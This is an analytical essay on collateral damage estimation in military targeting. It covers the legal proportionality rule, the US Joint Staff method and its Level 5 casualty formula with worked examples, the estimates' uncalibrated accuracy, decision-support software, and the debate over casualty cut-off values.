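# When Machines Quantify Value Tradeoffs That People Must Approve: The Case of Collateral Damage Estimation

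## The legal judgement and the place of the machine in it

Collateral damage estimation is the standard procedure by which a military predicts the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage a strike will cause. Armed forces need these predictions because the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, forbids attacks even on legitimate targets if the civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The law leaves that judgement to people, usually commanders, who must make it before anyone releases a weapon. The figures they use increasingly come from software. Software can predict casualties without a standard for how many would be too many, but to recommend a strike it needs a tradeoff between civilian harm and military gain built into its design, explicitly or implicitly.

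### The proportionality rule

States adopted *Additional Protocol I* in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks on military targets when the civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects they may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test. If the excess becomes apparent only later, for example when the aircraft is already on its way, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack.

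The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the rule still binds them as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that state practice establishes the rule for both wars between states and civil wars. A speaker from the Israel Defense Forces, giving personal views at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), accepted that custom requires precautions in attack but noted disputes about how closely the customary duties match the Protocol's wording.

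*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), written for the London institute Chatham House, gives working meanings for most of the rule's terms. Harm is incidental when it happens in the course of an attack on a military objective. If the attacker aims at civilians, other rules forbid the attack outright, so there is nothing to weigh. The harm that counts is death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Gillard includes disease under injury and sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, though it is hard to measure. Displacement does not count by itself, but the destruction of people's homes should be given more weight because it displaces them.

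Expected harm is what a reasonable person in the planner's place should have foreseen, with the information that the planner had or could reasonably have obtained. Foreseeable harm counts regardless of how many steps separate it from the explosion. If bombing a power station stops a water purification plant and people fall ill as a result, those illnesses belong in the assessment as long as each step was foreseeable. The assessment excludes harm that another actor inflicts without any physical effect of the attack. Gillard gives the example of an enemy who executes prisoners in revenge. Foreseeable harm with a low probability still counts, but it carries less weight. However, the experts who drafted a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree whether, or how far, to count knock-on effects.

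The wording is narrower for military advantage, which must be concrete and direct, meaning an identifiable gain that results from the attack itself. Political benefits, lower civilian morale and speculative gains do not qualify. Many states add that they look at the advantage of an attack "considered as a whole". Gillard illustrates this with the diversionary attacks on the Pas de Calais in 1944, which make sense only in light of the Normandy landing they protected. A state that assesses advantage this broadly must assess civilian harm as broadly. Because the harm, unlike the advantage, need not be direct, an estimate limited to the blast area leaves out some of the harm that the rule covers.

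Neither the treaty nor the military manuals define "excessive". The Red Cross's draft said "proportionate", but some states rejected that word and the negotiators settled on "excessive". Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, harm is a war crime only if it is "clearly excessive", but that higher threshold applies to individual criminal liability. Gillard finds no sign that the imbalance has to be large for an attack to break the underlying rule.

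### Precautions first, then a judgement without hindsight

The weighing comes late in the sequence of duties. Article 57 first requires constant care to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Several states read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account.

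The proportionality rule then applies to whatever harm is left. If an attacker expects to kill three civilians, but could get the same result with a smaller bomb and kill none, the attack is unlawful even if three deaths would not have been excessive. This is easy to miss when only one casualty figure is presented.

The judgement concerns the expected effects of an attack, given the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, so neither a high death toll nor the absence of casualties settles whether the attack was lawful. Both the gain and the civilian loss are uncertain, and a commander may have to weigh a small, almost certain gain against a large civilian loss that will probably not happen.

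Lawyers test such a decision against what a reasonable military commander would have concluded in the same position. Experts disagree about how objective that test is. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gisel, 2018) records a meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec in 2016. One of them held that the standard is inherently subjective, however honest and rational the commander. Another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation, and that commanders do not train to decide that way. The participants suggested several ways to make the assessment more objective, including training, military lawyers, referral up the chain of command, and technology to help calculate the expected incidental harm. Their suggestions did not include using a machine to judge when the harm is excessive.

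The duty also extends beyond the commander. A pilot who sees more civilians than the planners expected has to reassess the attack. Some of the experts at Quebec pointed out that an army that gives such decisions to an officer without the necessary experience remains responsible for the result, even where the officer's personal guilt is doubtful.

### Why the law gives no formula

The law has no table of permitted losses to make its vague standard precise. The best-known explanation for this comes from a committee that reported in 2000 to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, in which about 500 civilians died, and advised against opening an investigation. It found the extreme cases easy. A military may not bomb a refugee camp because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may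 bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In cases between these extremes, the committee wrote, the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values".

The committee listed the questions that a commander applying the rule must still answer: what relative values to assign to the military advantage and the civilian harm, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger an attacker must accept for its own troops in order to spare civilians. It thought that the answers might vary with the commander's background and values, that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values, and that even commanders would not always agree in close cases. The committee offered no data for this, and researchers have since tested how far trained people agree. It also expected many cases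 in which reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, in the Red Cross's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, similarly accept that commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement, and rely on them to use it with common sense and good faith. But they add that where there is reason to hesitate, the interests of the civilian population should prevail. To follow that advice, a commander needs to know how doubtful the case is, which a casualty figure alone does not show.

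None of this makes the judgement arbitrary. Gillard concedes that military advantage and civilian harm have no common measure, but points out that courts face the same difficulty elsewhere, for instance when they balance a restriction of human rights against national security. Commanders make such assessments all the time. However, the law does not set a fixed amount of military advantage that outweighs one unit of civilian harm.

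### Three questions behind one number

A decision to strike raises three questions. The first, how many civilians the strike will probably kill or injure, is a question of fact. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, but investigators can visit the site later and compare the estimate with what happened. The second, how much harm would be excessive for the gain expected, is a question of value, which surveillance cannot settle. The third, who may decide, is a question of authority. The answer is in the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how soldiers may use force and who may authorise it.

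A single number can lead people to confuse all three. Suppose a screen shows a casualty estimate of 12 in a force whose cut-off value is 10, meaning that any strike with a higher estimate needs a general's approval. An analyst reads the 12 as a prediction, and a staff officer reads it as a reason to call the general. It is then easy to conclude that 12 casualties are too many and 9 are acceptable, although neither the prediction nor the cut-off value supports that conclusion.

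The question of fact also involves value choices, which are choices in a method that facts alone cannot settle because they determine what matters or how much. Two of the committee's open points, what to include and over what time and area to measure, require such choices before anyone weighs anything. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the figure covers the wounded or only the dead, and whether it covers people who will fall ill next month because the water is dirty. A commander who sees only the total cannot tell what was decided.

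### From data to approval

A strike proposal passes through four stages: data, estimate, recommendation and approval. Real targeting is messier and can return to earlier stages, but this simple sequence shows where software is used. A decision support system is software that analyses data and gives estimates, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the use of AI in military decision-making once seemed distant but is now a reality. Its concerns include systems that inform decisions about who or what to attack, and how.

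The system sorts and labels data. It may combine drone video with intercepted calls and satellite images, and mark a building as a barracks or a house. An error here affects every later step, and so does the rule for doubtful cases. Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Software that assigns each person to the likelier category would apply a different rule.

In the estimation step, the system predicts how many people will be in the area at a given hour and what a given weapon will do to them. The case for using a machine is clearest at this step, because the questions are factual and people are poor at adding up many small probabilities.

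Another kind of output is the recommendation, which ranks one strike above another or puts a particular weapon and time at the top of a list. To produce it, the system must have some way of comparing lives with military gains. The system also determines which options the commander can compare. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible method means little in practice if the system never shows the commander the slower or more expensive option.

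The approver is the person with legal authority to accept or reject the recommendation. At this stage, the software presents the options and records the approver's answer. A person who approves what someone or something else has prepared is ratifying it. The legal duty is the same whether the approver weighs harm against advantage afresh or approves in a few seconds without weighing them.

### An invented proposal

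An armed group keeps three rocket launchers in the ground-floor workshop of a four-storey building, in a town under government attack. Families live on the floors above. A government colonel may approve any strike with a casualty estimate of up to 5. Strikes with a higher estimate go to a general for approval.

The colonel's decision support system offers two options. A strike at nine this evening has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launchers and a casualty estimate of 4. A strike with the same bomb at eleven tomorrow morning, when most of the residents will be out, has a casualty estimate of 1, but its chance of success is 60 per cent because the group may have moved the launchers by then. Either strike would probably destroy a transformer beside the building that powers the pumps supplying water to about 4,000 people, and neither estimate includes the harm from losing that supply.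 The system recommends this evening, and the colonel has ten minutes to answer.

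## How a strike becomes a casualty number

The colonel's screen shows a casualty estimate of 4 for this evening and 1 for tomorrow morning. In the US armed forces, trained analysts follow a fixed procedure to produce such estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is a public version of that procedure, numbered 01B, and applies to every US service and regional command. By January 2021, when the trade publication Defense Daily examined the procedure, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using a classified successor, 01C. Another version, 01D, dates from 2021. Some of the radii, tables and rules may have changed since 2015, but Central Command's description of 01C as a deliberate process that trained analysts carry out also fits 01B.

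Analysts first look for a weapon and a way of using it that keep civilians out of danger. They estimate casualties only if that search fails or if the type of target always requires an estimate. If a strike passes one of the earlier checks, the commander sees it labeled "low," with no casualty number.

### Five questions before an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that someone must answer before any attack:

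1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as a chemical store within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the military advantage expected, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

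The steps follow the same order as the law, with precautions first and the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage last. The analyst is not responsible for identifying the target but must confirm that someone has done so. If nobody has, the process stops.

The fifth question combines a question of value with a question of authority. In the chapter on casualty estimates, the Joint Staff repeats only the second half, whether the decision must go up to the next level of command, which is the only half that can be answered with arithmetic. The chapter restates the proportionality rule a few lines later.

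### Drawing the hazard area

To answer the second question, an analyst needs the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon's danger to people or buildings exceeds the method's preset threshold. The radius combines the reach of the warhead's most dangerous effect with the distance by which the weapon may miss.

The miss distance has two sources. The weapon may not land where the crew aimed it, and the target may not be exactly where the coordinates place it. For each error, engineers take the radius that covers 90 per cent of cases, and they combine the two as a root sum of squares:

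total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres (invented figures), the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. This is less than their sum of 14 metres because the two errors are seldom both at their worst and in the same direction.

A joint technical group on munitions publishes tables of these radii for US conventional weapons. It bases them on weapons tests, observations from combat and computer models of the physics, and rounds the results up. The analyst measures the radius outward from the aim point, or from the outline of the whole target, and the area inside is the hazard area. The method defines the risk to civilians in this area as unacceptable, and where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk is a value choice.

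Next the analyst searches the hazard area for "collateral objects", meaning civilian or otherwise protected people and things. A building of any size counts unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof. If the only imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

### Five levels, each with a smaller circle

If the hazard area contains no collateral objects, the result is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If it contains any, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level. Each level generally allows a smaller radius, because it limits the attacker to a more specific weapon or a more careful way of using it.

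| Level | What the analyst works with | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius for almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory | Any of those weapons, without tactical restrictions |
| 2 | One radius for precision-guided weapons with a single warhead, another for guided cluster weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead with its fuze or delivery system | The weapon as analysed |
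| 4 | The same, plus the construction of nearby buildings and usually a delay fuze | The weapon as analysed, with the tighter restrictions |
| 5 | The number of people likely to be in the affected places | A strike whose casualty estimate does not exceed the cut-off value, in some cases only at certain hours |

At Levels 1 to 4, "high" means that the analyst has more work to do. It can be the final rating only at Level 5. "Low" covers a wide range of situations, from a depot in an empty desert to a house where the analyst expects four casualties and the cut-off value is five.

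At Level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give some protection from bomb fragments, and so shifts to assessing mainly whether the blast would damage the buildings around the target. If the analyst finds a known outdoor gathering place inside the Level 3 hazard area, the case goes to Level 5.

Attackers have five main ways to shrink the danger:

- A delay fuze lets the bomb explode underground or inside the target building, which absorbs most of the fragments, though an underground burst throws debris out of the crater.
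- A burst in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but increases the danger to people in the open.
- The direction of approach matters because most of the lethal effects travel forward from the explosion.
- Walls, other buildings or trees may shield a house that stands behind them.
- Moving the aim point may take a house out of the hazard area altogether.

Each restriction has a drawback. A bomb that explodes underground may do less damage to the target, and a crew that must approach from one direction may have to fly over air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore describe the method as a way to balance the risk of collateral damage against the risks to the mission and to their own forces.

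Some targets go to Level 5 regardless of the geometry, including "dual-use" buildings, which serve both military and civilian purposes, and places where the enemy holds civilians as human shields. Planners must also estimate casualties if they cannot keep the weapon's effects away from a chemical or radiological hazard. An analyst would probably treat the colonel's building as dual-use.

### The Level 5 formula

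For each affected building or outdoor place, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The analyst first calculates the building's floor area by multiplying its length, width and number of floors. The analyst then estimates what share of the building lies within the relevant radius and rounds that share to the nearest 5 per cent.

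The analyst takes population density, the number of people per 1,000 square feet, from a table for the country or region. The table has separate entries for schools, hospitals, restaurants, apartment blocks and several classes of family home, each with figures for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays. The figures are based on what planners take to be normal local habits and on standard maximum densities for each activity. If soldiers nearby or surveillance of people's daily routines can provide a better figure for a particular house, the analyst should use it.

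The casualty factor represents the share of those people whom the strike will kill or injure. It is always either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for outdoor areas and for the affected part of a dual-use target. For other buildings, it depends on distance. The analyst divides the hazard area into an inner and an outer ring at half the effects radius. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner ring and 0.25 if only the outer ring touches it.

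The analyst adds up the results for all the places, separately for day, night and any event. The total includes human shields if the planners cannot protect them from the weapon's effects, and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from toxic plumes or floods. The analyst rounds up to the next whole number only after adding all of these.

### One house, three results

Suppose a family house next to a target measures 50 by 40 feet and has two floors, so its total area is 4,000 square feet. Half of it lies within the effects radius, and the density table gives 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 5 by night. These densities and the cut-off value of 5 are invented.

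With a casualty factor of 1.0, the daytime estimate is 2,000 / 1,000 × 2 × 1.0 = 4, and the night-time estimate is 2 × 5 × 1.0 = 10. With a factor of 0.25, the estimates for the same house are 1 by day and 2.5 by night, which the analyst rounds up to 3.

| Part of the house affected | Casualty factor | Day | Night | Result with a cut-off value of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.0 | 4 | 10 | Low, "day attack only" |
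| Half | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | Low, at any hour |
| All | 1.0 | 8 | 20 | High |

In the top row, the night estimate of 10 is twice the cut-off value, but the result is still "low" because the attacker can wait for daylight. The result is "high" only if every available estimate exceeds the cut-off value. A strike rated "high" needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

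Events can raise or lower the estimate. If a festival fills the house with relatives and raises the estimate for those hours to 18, the restriction prohibits attacking during the festival. With a cut-off value of 3, both the day and night estimates are too high. But if the family spends Friday prayers elsewhere and the estimate for that hour is 1, the result is "low" with an instruction to attack only during prayers.

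The estimate is proportional to the density. If the night-time density were 2.5 instead of 5, the estimate in the first row would be exactly 5. That does not exceed the cut-off, so the strike would no longer be restricted to daylight. An analyst who has seen the house only from above may have little basis for choosing between 2.5 and 5.

The casualty factor changes abruptly at the edge of the inner ring. If that edge just reaches the wall, the factor is 1.0 and the night estimate is 10. If the planners move the aim point a metre farther away, the factor drops to 0.25 and the estimate to 3. The real danger to the people inside does not fall by three quarters over one metre. A method with two factors is quick to use, but it can give similar strikes very different numbers.

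The result can even depend on when the analyst rounds. Two such houses, each with an estimate of 2.5, total 5, which counts as "low". An analyst who rounded each estimate to 3 before adding would get 6 and restrict the strike.

Both of the colonel's options would also be labelled "low", so the label gives the colonel no reason to prefer the morning. The legal duty to minimise incidental civilian harm might still be a reason, depending on how much success the colonel would have to give up.

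### What its authors want from it, and what they warn against

The Joint Chiefs of Staff present the method as a way to help commanders obey the law of war. They want commands at every level to apply it the same way. Analysts must pass one exam on using the method and another on the policy behind it, and they must recertify if they go a year without making an estimate.

The method is also meant to be fast, with steps simple enough for a trained analyst to use when a target may soon disappear. When the full procedure takes too long, aircrews or controllers on the ground can make a shortened "field" estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Staff calls this shortened version a degraded mode with a higher risk of error. The Joint Staff also insists that the method should never be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target.

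The strongest practical argument for the procedure is probably that it makes people look for ways to reduce harm before Level 5, and this argument holds even if the casualty formula is inexact. An analyst who finds a school inside the first circle has to consider a smaller warhead, a delay fuze or another aim point. A commander who relied on experience alone might also think of these, but would have no standard tables or checklist, and the decision would be harder to review later.

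The Joint Staff describes collateral damage estimation as a mixture of probability, statistics and "operational art", and tells analysts and commanders not to treat its values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". At Level 5, analysts must never portray an estimate as a precise "casualty count". They must also tell the commander, on the graphic or aloud, about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the techniques they used to reduce the risk of collateral damage.

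Part of the uncertainty comes from choices that the rules leave open. When the buildings around a target differ in strength, an analyst may base the radius on the nearest building or the weakest one, or calculate a separate radius for each. Using the weakest can give a higher casualty estimate. Two competent analysts could follow the rules and produce different numbers for the same strike, which is why the Joint Staff requires them to be consistent and to state their assumptions. But the final number has no range, so an estimate of 4 based on a week of surveillance looks the same as one based on a regional table.

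*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), also calls the method a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". It defines estimation as evaluating the probability that a strike will injure or kill civilians, either directly or through damage to a structure. The French Defence Staff decides which probability levels the estimators use, with 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent given as examples. But an authority that fails to follow the procedure, even unintentionally, may face severe military or criminal penalties.

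### How accurate are the estimates?

Nobody has published a systematic answer to how well collateral damage estimates predict outcomes. In 2010 a study for the Joint Staff called for real-world data to validate the tools and processes. *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, a follow-on study from 2018, repeated the call, Defense Daily reported. Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA co-wrote it and had also worked on the 2010 study. The 2018 study found that the formal process, "as rigorous as it is", had never been calibrated against real-world data to test how well it predicts outcomes.

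The study proposed comparing the casualty estimates with operational data to find the kinds of situations in which the model is wrong. It did not assume that the estimates are too low. Correcting overestimates would free commanders from a false concern, while correcting underestimates would reveal harm that approvers currently fail to foresee.

Defense Daily also reported the Pentagon's position that the process is rigorous and routinely updated with analysis of weapons and strikes. Both claims could be true. Test data can show how far a bomb throws fragments, and a review of past strikes can show how often it lands where the crew aimed it. This would improve the radius, but it would not show whether there were really five people per 1,000 square feet in the house or whether a quarter of those in the outer ring were hurt, so testing the casualty estimate requires comparing it with the actual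 casualties.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the method's output a conservative picture of the risk, and several features do raise the estimate. The tables use radii rounded upward, the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead, and maximum densities. Other features lower the estimate, such as leaving out passers-by whom nobody can predict. Without data on outcomes, it is impossible to know whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

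A proper comparison of estimates with actual casualties would be difficult. Suppose 200 strikes each had an estimate of 3 casualties, for a total of 600, and investigators later found 900. The estimates would be too low by a third overall, but the whole error might come from night strikes on apartment blocks, with the other estimates sound. The comparison would also have to include strikes that passed at Levels 1 to 4, which have no casualty estimate to check. Estimates for strikes that commanders cancelled because the number was high would be hard to check, since those strikes have no outcome.

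Lewis told Defense Daily that there was a "systematic problem" of strikes on structures causing civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval. His judgement is informed, but he gave no rate. He said the calibration had not happened because there were no dedicated resources and nobody within the military was responsible for pushing such work forward.

The article's main example is a US strike in West Mosul on 17 March 2017. Two Islamic State snipers were on the second floor of a building, with Iraqi troops within 65 metres of it. A guided bomb with a delay fuze killed the snipers but also set off explosives the group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated, concluded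 that the officer would have judged proportionality very differently if he had known, and would not have approved the strike.

This case is poor evidence about the formula, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to recalibrate it. The planners had made no estimate just before the strike, not even an informal one, because the threat to the troops was immediate and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. John Emery, a scholar who has written about the ethics of these estimates, told the publication that the planners had assumed away a high probability of civilian casualties. Whoever is right about the blame, the decisive error was the belief about who was in the building, since any formula that multiplies by occupancy gives zero when the occupancy is set to zero.

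A footnote to the five questions in the Joint Staff's 2015 instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets, citing feedback from operations. When attackers mistake a civilian house for the target, the casualty estimate counts only the neighbours and omits the civilians inside, an error that more accurate radii would not correct.

### Which steps software performs

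Software has supported these estimates for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) listed two authorised programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. By 2019, according to a US Air Force document, the joint community had mandated another program, DCiDE, for analysing collateral damage from physical weapons.

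The method does not depend on any of these tools. Under the 2015 version, an analyst may use the tables with or without an automated tool, and could work out a Level 5 estimate with a printed worksheet and a pocket calculator. Central Command told Defense Daily that neither the instruction nor the method is "an algorithm or computer program", and that tools such as DCiDE need direct input from trained analysts. The Pentagon had released nothing on whether DCiDE helps reduce civilian casualties, and Lewis said when asked that "we don't really have an answer".

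More specialised programs handle physics that a worksheet cannot. Analysts may use accredited software to estimate how much walls and terrain shield a building. Ordinary line-of-sight tools may misjudge this shielding because they do not model how fuzes and warheads behave. If an attack could release a toxic plume, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs a hazard prediction model. If planners cannot avoid the hazard, the analyst adds any resulting casualties to the estimate.

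All these programs depend on the quality of their inputs. Automated tools need accurate positions for protected sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from some coarser imagery are not accurate enough. If a database places a clinic 20 metres from its true position, the software may draw a correct circle but wrongly show the clinic outside it.

AI can influence the casualty estimate without any change to the formula. Central Command's analysts already study civilians' daily routines and use algorithms to inform targeting, according to Defense Daily, although these public accounts do not show AI producing the estimate. AI would most likely affect the figure for population density. The rules let analysts replace the regional table with current intelligence, so a program that counted people in drone video could supply the density for a particular house. That count might improve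 on a table of regional habits, but it might also miss everyone who stayed indoors. The analyst would then multiply the undercount by the same factor of 1.0 or 0.25.

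## The cut-off value: a rule about who decides that can become a rule about what is acceptable

A casualty estimate affects a decision only when someone compares it with another number, which in the US method of 2009 and 2015 was the cut-off value. Both options on the colonel's screen are below the cut-off of 5, so the colonel may decide without asking anyone. Whether either strike would be lawful is a separate question. The main dispute about cut-off values is whether people under pressure confuse the authority to decide with lawfulness.

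### What the number decides

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 definition, the combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region, must refer any strike above the cut-off value to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement delegate that decision. Defense Daily reported that in Iraq and Syria, a strike commander whose estimate was too high might only have to ask the head of the air operations centre.

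Part of the reason for referral is political. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to consider the political consequences of a strike, as well as the harm to civilians, when deciding whether a target was sensitive enough to refer to a higher authority. A government can therefore set a low cut-off value because it fears losing an ally, even where the law would allow more harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs also wrote that the method does not add to or reduce a commander's duties under the law of war.

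The cut-off value counts the injured as well as the dead, so five shrapnel wounds count the same as five deaths against a limit of 5. It does not count destroyed homes.

Two more invented proposals show how far authority and legality can diverge. In the first, the colonel's staff want to bomb a supply lorry with a broken engine. The casualty estimate is 3, because a family lives beside the yard where the lorry is parked. Losing the lorry would delay the armed group by a day or two. The colonel has the authority to approve this strike, but it would almost certainly break the proportionality rule, because hardly any reasonable commander would think a lorry already out of action was worth three casualties.

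In the second case, the group has rockets aimed at a bridge that 600 government soldiers are about to cross. The casualty estimate is nine, and no other weapon can reach the launchers in time. A reasonable commander could well find nine casualties not excessive for saving a battalion, but the colonel still has to call the general. Ordering the strike without calling would violate the rules of engagement, even though the strike itself might be lawful.

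### A short history of the number

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that before September 2001 US commanders judged proportionality without a fixed limit. He traces the change to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. That day, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into his car in Kandahar. General Charles Wald wanted to fire, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten, who headed the drone cell, was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away and the Americans lost him.

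Some months later, Gersten said, Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four people beside the target, the commander could fire and the lawyers would have to drop their objections. Gersten is one participant recalling events two decades later, and he dislikes cut-off values. If he is right, they were first meant to protect commanders from being second-guessed at least as much as to restrain them.

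The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Marc Garlasco worked on targeting for that war and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX on civilian protection. He told Defense Daily that planners took their population data from historical census figures, which he was sure were very old. Commanders were comparing a precise limit with estimates based on doubtful population data.

The cut-off value dates from at least as early as the 2009 instruction, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the term, its abbreviation and the referral rule. Some accounts nevertheless say that the United States introduced it in 2011, and Defense Daily describes the early limits as evolving into the term by that year. If the figure for Iraq is right, the practice is at least six years older than the published definition.

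In the war against Islamic State, the cut-off value varied with the target and the place. The targeting process was supposed to account for population density, the target's importance and nearby structures such as flats, mosques or bridges. The value was zero for most targets until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. As examples, Gersten gave 30 for someone like Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

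A cut-off value of zero sends every strike with an estimate above zero to a higher commander, but it does not forbid civilian casualties. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, still objects that zero is far stricter than the law. He argues that it prolongs the war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities, so sparing civilians near one target may lead to the deaths of other civilians. His argument is plausible, and Gersten confirms that discussions of a strike could take hours when there was time for them. But Deptula offers no count of strikes that came too late, or of people who died because of the delay.

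The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from version 01C of the method. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the military had not found them "either effective or useful", but gave no data. In 2021 officials and advocates were still discussing whether to bring the values back or replace them with a check that did not use a number.

### What its defenders say it does

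Geoffrey Corn, who teaches military law at Texas Tech University, says the cut-off value was meant to make commanders refer decisions to their superiors, not to settle how much harm is lawful or proportionate. The 2009 definition supports his account of the intention. It is harder to say whether the referrals improved any decisions.

The best public evidence on this comes from Gersten, who was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. When he expected to need a value of 14 or 15, he called his superiors, sometimes waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100". To Gersten this shows that the number made no difference to the decision, because everyone relied on the commander's judgement whenever the number was an obstacle.

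The same record could also mean that the cut-off value affected strikes before anyone asked for approval. An officer who has to wake a four-star general will probably not do it for a weak target. Gersten may have decided against some calls, and planners may have redesigned some strikes so that no call was needed. Deciding between these readings would require records of strikes that planners dropped or changed after the estimate exceeded the cut-off, and the Pentagon has published none.

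Sarah Holewinski, who advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and then ran the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, defends the value on other grounds. She told Defense Daily that it forces a conversation, at the start of a campaign, about which civilian casualties are acceptable. Her defence is in tension with Corn's, since he says the number has nothing to do with acceptability. If she is right, officers further down the chain can hardly be blamed for treating the number as the outcome of that conversation.

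Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was "strong evidence" that lower values meant better outcomes for civilians. He said harm came down when the value set from the top was 1 or 5. The pattern may well be real, but the cause is hard to isolate. The looser rules of late 2016 coincided with the battle for Mosul, a large and crowded city where civilian deaths would probably have risen under any rules. A fair test would compare similar targets in similar streets under different values.

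Garlasco doubts the cut-off value because nobody has tested the estimates behind it. He said that the US military stopped its ground investigations in 2015, and that a limit on a number nobody can trust serves little purpose. This is a serious problem for Corn's argument in particular, because referral depends on a high estimate. If analysts badly underestimate the harm from a strike, it never reaches the general, even though a second opinion would matter most in those cases. Woods sees the same weakness as a reason to keep the value. He said he might have been more relaxed about losing it if the military could measure the harm it causes and learn from its errors, but he thought it could not, so he wanted to keep a crude check.

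### The charge that it becomes a licence

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) argues that the cut-off value turns civilian harm into a numerical tolerance. The law requires a commander to weigh each attack in its own circumstances. She thinks a fixed benchmark pushes that judgement towards a calculation that the commander merely approves. She warns that decision support systems will extend this habit, because they can produce casualty figures faster and for many more targets. She has also argued elsewhere that the number distracts commanders from precautions, so that they come to see civilian harm as routine and stop asking how to avoid it.

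Dorsey writes that a strike below the threshold may go ahead without higher approval or further steps to ensure that it is legal. The US rules do allow such a strike without higher approval, but skipping further steps to ensure legality would be a misuse of the threshold, since the proportionality rule applies however low the estimate is.

But the method's wording makes this mistake easy, and a tired officer could easily take it as clearance to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that after a "low" result, the methodology "supports engagement of the desired target". They also say that the commander uses the casualty estimate to determine, under the rules of engagement, both whether a strike may go ahead and who may approve it.

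The variation by target gives her a stronger argument. If the value were only about authority, it could be the same for every target in a campaign. When it is 30 for bin Laden and zero for a minor commander, someone has judged how much civilian harm each kind of target might justify before anyone knows which house the target will be in or who else will be there. That judgement may be a sensible guide to when a general should review an attack, but it also closely resembles the weighing that the law leaves to the person deciding on the attack.

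The evidence on precautions is mixed. An analyst who follows the US procedure has already looked for ways to reduce harm before comparing the estimate with the cut-off value. But a cut-off of 5 then gives planners with an estimate of 6 a good reason to find one more precaution, and gives no such reason to planners with an estimate of 4, who have the same legal duty to minimise harm. The planners at 6 can also get under the cut-off without protecting anyone, by choosing a lower figure for population density.

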